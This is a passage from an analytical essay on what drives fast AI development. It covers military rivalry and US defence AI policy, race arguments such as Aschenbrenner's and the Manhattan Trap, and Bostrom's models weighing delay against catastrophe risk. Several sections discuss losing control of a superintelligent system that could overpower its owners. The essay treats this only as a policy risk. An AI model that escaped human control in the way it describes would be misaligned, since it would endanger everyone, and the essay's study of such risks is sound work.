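Rival states, unlike rival companies, can go to war and bomb each other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

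### Handing decisions to machines

The second route starts on the battlefield. If one side's drones wait for a person to approve each target and the other side's don't, the first side loses drones while its operators are deciding. Commanders on both sides therefore have a reason to remove the approval step. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article for the national security site Lawfare, reports that Russia and Ukraine both already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

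For an AI's mistake to kill a million people, militaries would have to extend delegation from single shots, such as a drone firing at a tank, to decisions about escalation, and probably to nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating part of the decision to retaliate, is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

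This chain can break because higher-stakes decisions don't necessarily have to be made faster. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and naval guns have done this automatically for decades. A president whose submarines would survive a first strike has time to wait before responding. Waiting would be riskier if AI made submarines easy to find, so a race for more capable systems could also create pressure to automate.

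Governments can also agree to keep people in charge. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise would offer less protection if a leader with minutes to decide simply approved whatever the computer recommended. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of reliance because AI systems can miss things that people grasp intuitively, and because adversaries can manipulate those systems. They accept that a machine might decide more rationally than a frightened human.

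### Speed as official policy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the defence department. In the memorandum, he calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He writes that officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...".

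This sentence seems to officially endorse the bargain in the race models, but its meaning is uncertain because the memorandum never defines alignment. When Arbel and Tokson quote it, they add "between humans and AI" in brackets, which makes it about AI systems pursuing the wrong aims. The surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so Hegseth may have meant imperfect agreement among offices and plans.

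The orders in the memorandum are clearer:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying them.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The "blockers" Hegseth wants to eliminate include policies on testing, evaluation and certification.
- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
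- One of seven leading projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Contracts for AI must permit "any lawful use", a demand that has since brought the department into conflict with Anthropic.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth repeated the point about testing in a speech, calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He gave rivalry as the reason, saying that America had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

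This is more direct evidence of competitive pressure on safety than anything the AI companies have published. A company might promise in its policy to match a careless rival's speed with regret, whereas Hegseth treats slowness as the greater danger from the start. But an order to remove barriers doesn't establish which tests the department has skipped, and the board can't waive laws. The administration has also become somewhat more careful since. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes an executive order and a national security memorandum from June 2026 as a "more cautious, custodial stance", although both are still meant to speed up the adoption of advanced AI.

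On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said Ukraine had shown that an army must be able to adapt quickly. A memorandum of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Creating the command requires legislation, so Congress could set conditions. But the memorandum says that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

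The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than America does. The plan covers buying and improving drones faster, but does not specify how much a drone may decide by itself.

China's armed forces have a similar ambition. Their doctrine describes three stages of modernisation: mechanised forces, "informatised" forces linked by digital networks, and "intelligentised" forces that use AI throughout. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi's report to the Communist Party congress in 2022 called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds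 to follow.

Each side's publications can therefore give the other reasons to hurry. But both sides describe using AI throughout their forces, so these texts are good evidence of pressure to automate war and much weaker evidence of a race to build superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for such a contest in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China could get it first, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead.

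Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

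Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq did in the Gulf War. Such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, by using better sensors to locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and automated factories to build thousands of interceptors.

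China was behind the United States in AI in 2024, but Aschenbrenner thought it could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. He also thought that if China won the race, its rulers could make their power permanent, because robot soldiers and police would not rebel.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would give a country time for safety work, whereas most arguments for racing treat safety as a burden. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". He proposes that once the United States was certain to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

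Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would collapse. The arms agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that secretly broke the agreement could dominate the others.

This is a serious argument that people who care about safety can make, but it depends on the leader later choosing to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that China would passively accept defeat, and note that a monopoly on superintelligence could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

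Military rivalry may also involve malice. In a pure security dilemma, both states want only to be safe. If China's leaders want to dominate other countries, the danger comes partly from that aim. Aschenbrenner says he does not know their intentions, but argues that the Chinese state's record makes it reckless to trust them.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue from these premises that racing would defeat its own purpose in three ways.

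The first risk is war. If superintelligence would end China's ability to deter an attack, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it finishes, by sabotage or by force. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can get in, China can steal the work and keep up, and if they can't, it may have to attack. China would hold off only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the Americans had got, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. It is unlikely to miss the progress of a project that needs enormous data centres. If it expected to win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

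The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. A lead is decisive only if capabilities rise too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed also leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

The third danger is that even a controllable system would give the few people who control it decisive power at home. A country that raced to protect liberal democracy could lose it to the people running the project.

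Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, so each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example the payoffs, with A's first, are as follows:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The published table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which contradicts the paper's explanation and is probably a slip.)

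If B holds back with probability p, A can expect a payoff of 10p by holding back too, and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so on these figures A needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that B will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification need not be perfect.

In a far less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would do the same.

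The confidence a government needs in its rival falls from 90 to 11 per cent because, in the payoff table, racing is disastrous even for the winner. In the second example, a government that saw a 50 per cent chance of losing control would need only 50 per cent confidence. So the two sides disagree more about how dangerous superintelligence is than about game theory.

Verification is the other weak point. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centres. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Inspectors would also have trouble if the companies closest to superintelligence sold their models to the public, because the dangerous project and the commercial product might be the same.

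The paper's argument is strongest against the view that a single breakthrough would decide everything. It is much weaker against the case for keeping an ordinary military or economic edge, which is all Hegseth's strategy requires. Katzke and Futerman distinguish seeking such an edge from racing to superintelligence.

### Whether there is a race at all

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armed forces were not in an AI arms race. He estimated that AI was only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, far too little for an arms race in the usual sense, in which rivals expand their forces at an abnormal rate. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. In his view, armed forces compete to adopt AI well, and the advantage goes to whoever uses it best, not necessarily to whoever invented it.

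The budget share is a useful corrective, but it leaves out private investment. Hegseth's strategy relies on the "hundreds of billions" that companies are investing, so the armed forces can get powerful models without paying for most of their development. Scharre also didn't think the competition was safe just because it wasn't an arms race. He warned in the essay that faster warfare could reduce human control, and that people who believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing.

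Arbel and Tokson go further and reject the idea that AI development is a race. A race to the Moon ends when somebody lands there, but AI development has no such endpoint. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently stopping its AI research, and few of the politicians who talk about winning have proposed either.

They also argue that a leader's advances spread to its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. The release alone proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy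 its models' abilities.

Western countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that engineers can't easily write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI knowledge spreads more easily, which would make a lead in AI harder to keep. The main exception would be an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up. They doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but they are forecasting a process that has only begun.

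If rivals can steal a leader's technology, winning is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposes. The margin for safety is also smaller, because a two-year lead that theft can cut to two months leaves very little time for caution. The pressure to hurry remains even without a finish line. Car makers have no finish line, yet one of Uber's engineering teams switched off an emergency brake. Arbel and Tokson make a good case against racing as a policy, but they agree that rivalry makes people careless. They add that talk of a race helps to create one, since each country takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

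It is also doubtful that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. American policy hasn't been consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful H200 chips to China.

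China's public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and its military plans leave little doubt that it wants advanced AI for its armed forces. The evidence fits a country that is competing hard to use AI but hasn't staked its security on reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to do so if Americans keep insisting that the race is on.

### The Manhattan Project's missing rival

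In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project itself is a good test case for whether a race needs a real rival.

American and British leaders pursued the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get it first. In 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to build one, but the Allies didn't know this and continued at great expense. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August.

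For more than two years, then, fear of a rival had the same effect on the Manhattan Project as a real rival would have had. Better intelligence about the rival might have helped, but by the time it arrived, the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, some of its leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union, and it had spent close to $2 billion. If American leaders came to believe that China was racing to build superintelligence, that belief could speed up American AI development in the same way, whether or not it was true.

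The case suggests that removing the rival may not stop the work, though it doesn't prove that projects continue on momentum alone, because the war gave leaders a use for the bomb. Proof that China wasn't racing would remove one reason for American haste, but American companies would still compete with one another, and the armed forces would still want the product. The precedent is also weak evidence against the claim that competition is what drives dangerous projects, since this one reached its most dangerous stage after the competitor had dropped out.

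### Attempts at restraint

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, each government saw the other as the obstacle to a global approach to AI safety, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026). Officials from the two countries nevertheless held talks on AI while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

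Trump was blunter after the summit. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, and rejected cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He repeated the refusal on 29 September after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (Gillund, *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid*, Klassekampen, 2026). In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasted his refusal with the progress made at the summit.

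Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could slow down and then bargain from strength, whereas Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down or bargain. The comparison with hoaxes also matters, because both the trust dilemma and the self-interested moratorium that Roussel and colleagues describe require governments to believe that racing could be catastrophic for them.

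Rival governments can cooperate in some ways with very little trust. None of them gains if another loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

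Governments have made slightly more progress on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, United Nations talks ended with a pledge to hold more discussions and develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement left open whether the new rules would be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks produced no firm commitment to rein in the weapons, while a diplomat who favoured new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

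The countries that oppose a treaty are among those most likely to build such weapons, so a treaty without them would do little to reassure anyone facing their drones. If they joined, binding rules could ease the pressure on commanders to take people out of decisions to kill, provided each side could check how the other's weapons worked. Checking would be difficult, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

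## Utopian hopes and the cost of delay

A developer with no competitors or enemies could still be in a hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, and a benevolent person would have a reason to accept some danger to get the technology sooner.

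The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He mentions "existential risk" only as one name for a "demoralization campaign" against technology, so his count of deaths leaves out anyone a hurried AI might kill. Andreessen denies being a utopian, but Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The denial is hard to accept from someone who looks forward to a population of 50 billion and the settlement of other planets.

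Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes the potential benefits in more detail and with more restraint. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can both run experiments and analyse data. He doesn't expect instant cures, because cells take time to grow and drugs need trials. But he guesses that such an AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That could eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei doesn't use this to argue for racing to build AI, and he dislikes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

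Sam Altman has used similar hopes to argue for building faster. *Abundant Intelligence* (Altman, 2025) suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. Altman wrote that nobody would want to choose between the two, "so let's go build".

### What a year of delay is worth

Suppose a developer can launch a powerful AI now, with probability p of a disaster that destroys everything the AI would have brought. Or it can wait T years and launch with a lower probability of disaster, q. Each year of waiting loses a fraction δ of the prize, mainly because some people die before it arrives. Launching now is better if

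1 − p > (1 − q)e^(−δT).

The left side is the chance that an immediate launch goes well. The right side is the chance that a later launch goes well, multiplied by the share of the prize that remains by then. If δ is 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of the prize remains after ten years. If waiting cuts the risk to 5 per cent, it is worth 0.95 × 0.905, or about 0.86, so launching now is better if its risk is below about 14 per cent. If the prize did not shrink during the wait, launching now would be better only if its risk were below 5 per cent.

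The table gives the risk below which launching now is better, if waiting would cut the risk to 5 per cent.

| Yearly loss from delay (δ) | 1-year wait | 10-year wait | 30-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.75% | 5.7% | 11.9% | 24.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 14.0% | 29.6% |
| 2.5% | 7.3% | 26.0% | 55.1% |

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population of about 8.3 billion. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. So the wish to save lives justifies taking a large risk only if safety work reduces that risk slowly.

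The formula leaves out the value of the lives people would lead without AI, which they would lose in a disaster that killed everyone. This hardly matters if the prize is a thousand years of health, but it matters a great deal if the prize is modest. The formula also treats the prize as all or nothing. If weaker, safer systems delivered half the benefit during the wait, δ would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the threshold for a ten-year wait would fall from 14 to under 10 per cent. But waiting also has dangers, such as a war or a pandemic that better AI might have prevented, and the extra time might not make AI safer.

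The least realistic assumption is probably that a single developer decides when to launch and knows the risk, p. Suppose ten developers all want to save lives, and each makes an honest estimate of the risk. The one with the lowest estimate launches first, and that estimate is likely to be too low. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Benevolent developers could therefore launch too early even if none of them cared about winning.

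### When hope counsels patience

A larger potential benefit doesn't always justify moving faster. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the hope that people will one day settle the stars. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

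Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste at most about 1 per cent of the time available. An existential catastrophe, by which he means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, could waste all of it. He therefore considers a cut of one percentage point in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the formula, δ would be roughly one in a billion, so waiting ten years would raise the 5 per cent threshold by only about a millionth of a percentage point.

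The result is so different because Bostrom counts people who don't exist yet. If new people replace those who die during a delay, and enjoy the future just as much, the delay reduces the total value very little, though the people alive today may lose everything. Bostrom recognized this in 2003, writing that anyone concerned mainly with existing people would have to weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed.

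The argument for patience also works only if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. A developer who expects a careless rival to build advanced AI first can use the same numbers to justify racing, because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh almost any other consideration.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In 2026 Bostrom analyzed what delay would mean for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

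In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives them 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

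The 97 per cent figure compares launching immediately with never launching, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Averages also don't show how harm is distributed, so on this arithmetic a 96 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 96 per cent of people.

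Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Before launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and after a successful launch at m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety work advances. The launch date that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or today, if that is negative. The formula gives these waits:

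| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety work advances at a moderate pace, because very slow progress isn't worth waiting for and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

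If work reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, however high it was at the start. Another year of work would then remove almost two percentage points of risk, but 2.5 per cent of the people waiting would die during that year, which cancels the gain.

This result depends heavily on the assumed annual death rate of 2.5 per cent. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives people 40 more years on average, but it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual rate of 0.75 per cent, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right risk threshold is between 6 and 19 per cent, but the model clearly overstates how many people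 would die during a short delay.

In Bostrom's model, valuing distant years less usually lengthens the best wait before launch, while expecting a better quality of life afterwards shortens it. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours speed, since people who are old or sick have less time to wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. An executive who wanted only to live longer could therefore decide that the gamble was worth taking, as could one who wanted to save everybody.

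Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Competition makes that pause hard. Bostrom accepts that a developer can pause most safely by using up its lead over rivals, and that present leads are only a few months. Developers who took his advice would hurry now and count on being able to stop later, when they were closest to the prize. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or towards less scrupulous developers.

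In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom wants to extend, but he fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems", and he expected people to quote it as vague support for speed. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible one. He had also advised readers of the forum version not to fixate on the numbers.

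### Joining the race to make it safer

Good intentions can also add competitors. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, whereas the risks "are not predetermined". His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) calls the passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". If somebody is going to build it anyway, a person who fears the result may do more good by building it carefully than by staying out. A leading developer can study the most advanced models, show its rivals that precautions are practical, and get governments to listen.

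OpenAI began with a version of this argument. In May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and the following year founded Anthropic, which put more emphasis on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023. Altman has written of seeing colleagues "split off and become competitors".

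The obvious objection is that each laboratory founded to make the race safer gave the others one more rival. Suppose any existing developer that won the race would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a newcomer would have only a 10 per cent chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning and nothing else changes, its entry cuts the overall risk to 17.5 per cent. But if the extra competition pushes the others' risk above about 23 per cent, the newcomer has made the race more dangerous, even though it is safer than its rivals. New entrants have this kind of effect in several of the race models, though not all.

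The history can support either side. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. So Anthropic, a laboratory founded on safety, held back for less than a year, and the product that set off the commercial race came from another such laboratory. But rivals also adopted safety policies like Anthropic's, which they might not have done without its example. Google would probably have built powerful models in any case, since its researchers invented the transformer, but before ChatGPT it seemed in no hurry to release a chatbot to the public.

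When the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic claimed that AI was inevitable, they were partly predicting their own actions. Few people could build a frontier model in 2015 or 2021, and those few made rapid progress more likely by deciding to try. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, although OpenAI recognised the danger of a late-stage race in its 2018 charter and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

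### A family of utopian ideologies

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven overlapping movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A recurring hope among them is that technology will let people overcome their biological limits and eventually spread through space.

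Gebru and Torres point out that the same thinkers and donors appear in both these movements and the early history of the AI companies. They trace the underlying ideal of a superior intelligence to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that some of its prejudices survive in the effort to build AGI. In their view, talk of benefiting all humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for harming people now. They also object on engineering grounds that a system meant to do everything has no defined task to test it against, so nobody can establish that it is safe. They want researchers to build systems for specific purposes instead.

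The engineering objection doesn't depend on the history, which has drawn more criticism. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the idea treated a varied set of movements, including left-wing ones, as a single plot. An ideal's origins also don't show whether a forecast about AI is correct.

The bundle is also a poor guide to who wants to develop advanced AI quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both prominent Rationalists, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, while Andreessen calls the futurist Ray Kurzweil a "patron saint" and treats concern about existential risk as an enemy.

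But people who warn about AGI can speed it up by convincing others that it is possible and important. In a 2023 post, Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This supports the part of Gebru and Torres's history that matters most here, even if the descent from eugenics they trace explains little about how fast companies now move.

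### Whether belief moves the money

A cynic would say the hopes are advertising. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, an article in a newsletter that favours rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of his statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches".

Altman's posts give the cynic's view some support. The essay about having to choose between curing cancer and tutoring students also described increasing computing power as "the literal key to increasing revenue". A week after he published it, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. OpenAI apparently had computing power for the app, even though Altman had described it as scarce enough to force a choice between medicine and education. OpenAI could reply that popular products pay for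 research, and Altman has written that the founders never expected to have to build a product company.

Public statements can't settle the question, because a sincere believer and a good salesman would say much the same things. Choices made before there was money to be earned are better evidence. Altman's 2015 email was private and came years before OpenAI had a product to sell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruism, led the next, of $580 million, in 2022. Both rounds came before Anthropic released Claude. These investors may have wanted a profit too, but belief probably helped start the company.

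Utopian belief explains much less of the later investment. Anthropic raised more than a hundred times as much when it listed its shares in 2026, mostly from people who didn't need to believe in a utopian future to want a share of its earnings. Amazon also spends heavily on AI, though it wasn't founded to build AGI. Commercial competition would probably continue even if every utopian in the industry gave up those hopes.

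Another test would be how companies divide their computing power. A company hurrying mainly to cure disease should put a good deal of it into medicine, want to speed up clinical trials, which Amodei identifies as a bottleneck, and be willing to give up some revenue for either. Companies publish too little about how they use their computing power for outsiders to check.

Amodei, one of the AI industry's most hopeful leaders, has been willing to delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November he called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. About 7 million people die worldwide in six weeks, but delaying one company's model doesn't delay every cure by that long,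 and Amodei may think the added safety justifies the delay.

When AI leaders explain why slowing down is difficult, they tend to talk more about rivals than about patients who would wait longer for treatments. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise faster science and widely shared prosperity, but they also want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. They say the obstacle is that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". This is only modest evidence that competition concerns them more than the cost of delay, because blaming competitors is convenient for a company. Still, people who thought the cost of delay was decisive would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down.

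## Whether the three pressures act as one

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes AI will help cure most diseases, and he also describes an "entente strategy" for dealing with authoritarian states. A group of allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. The plan requires companies to build the technology, armed forces to gain a lead from it, and benefits large enough to tempt a rival government.

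Some writers think commerce, military rivalry and utopian hope have combined into a single force that drives AI faster than any of them would alone. If they are right, easing one pressure could slow AI by more than that pressure's direct effect. Suppose commercial competition brings a dangerous capability forward by six months, military rivalry by three and utopian hope by one. If the effects add up, ending the military rivalry delays the capability by three months. If the rivalry also helps companies escape rules that would have delayed them by four months, ending it delays the capability by seven. But if companies would build as fast as the supply of chips and engineers allows even without the rivalry, ending it causes no delay.

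### De Garis's version

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis gave an early version of the argument in *The Artilect War* (2001), which came out as a book in 2005. De Garis led a research group trying to build artificial brains, and had been writing about "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence, since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). The book predicts that people will split into Cosmists, whose desire to build artilects is almost religious, and Terrans, who fear that artilects will exterminate humanity.

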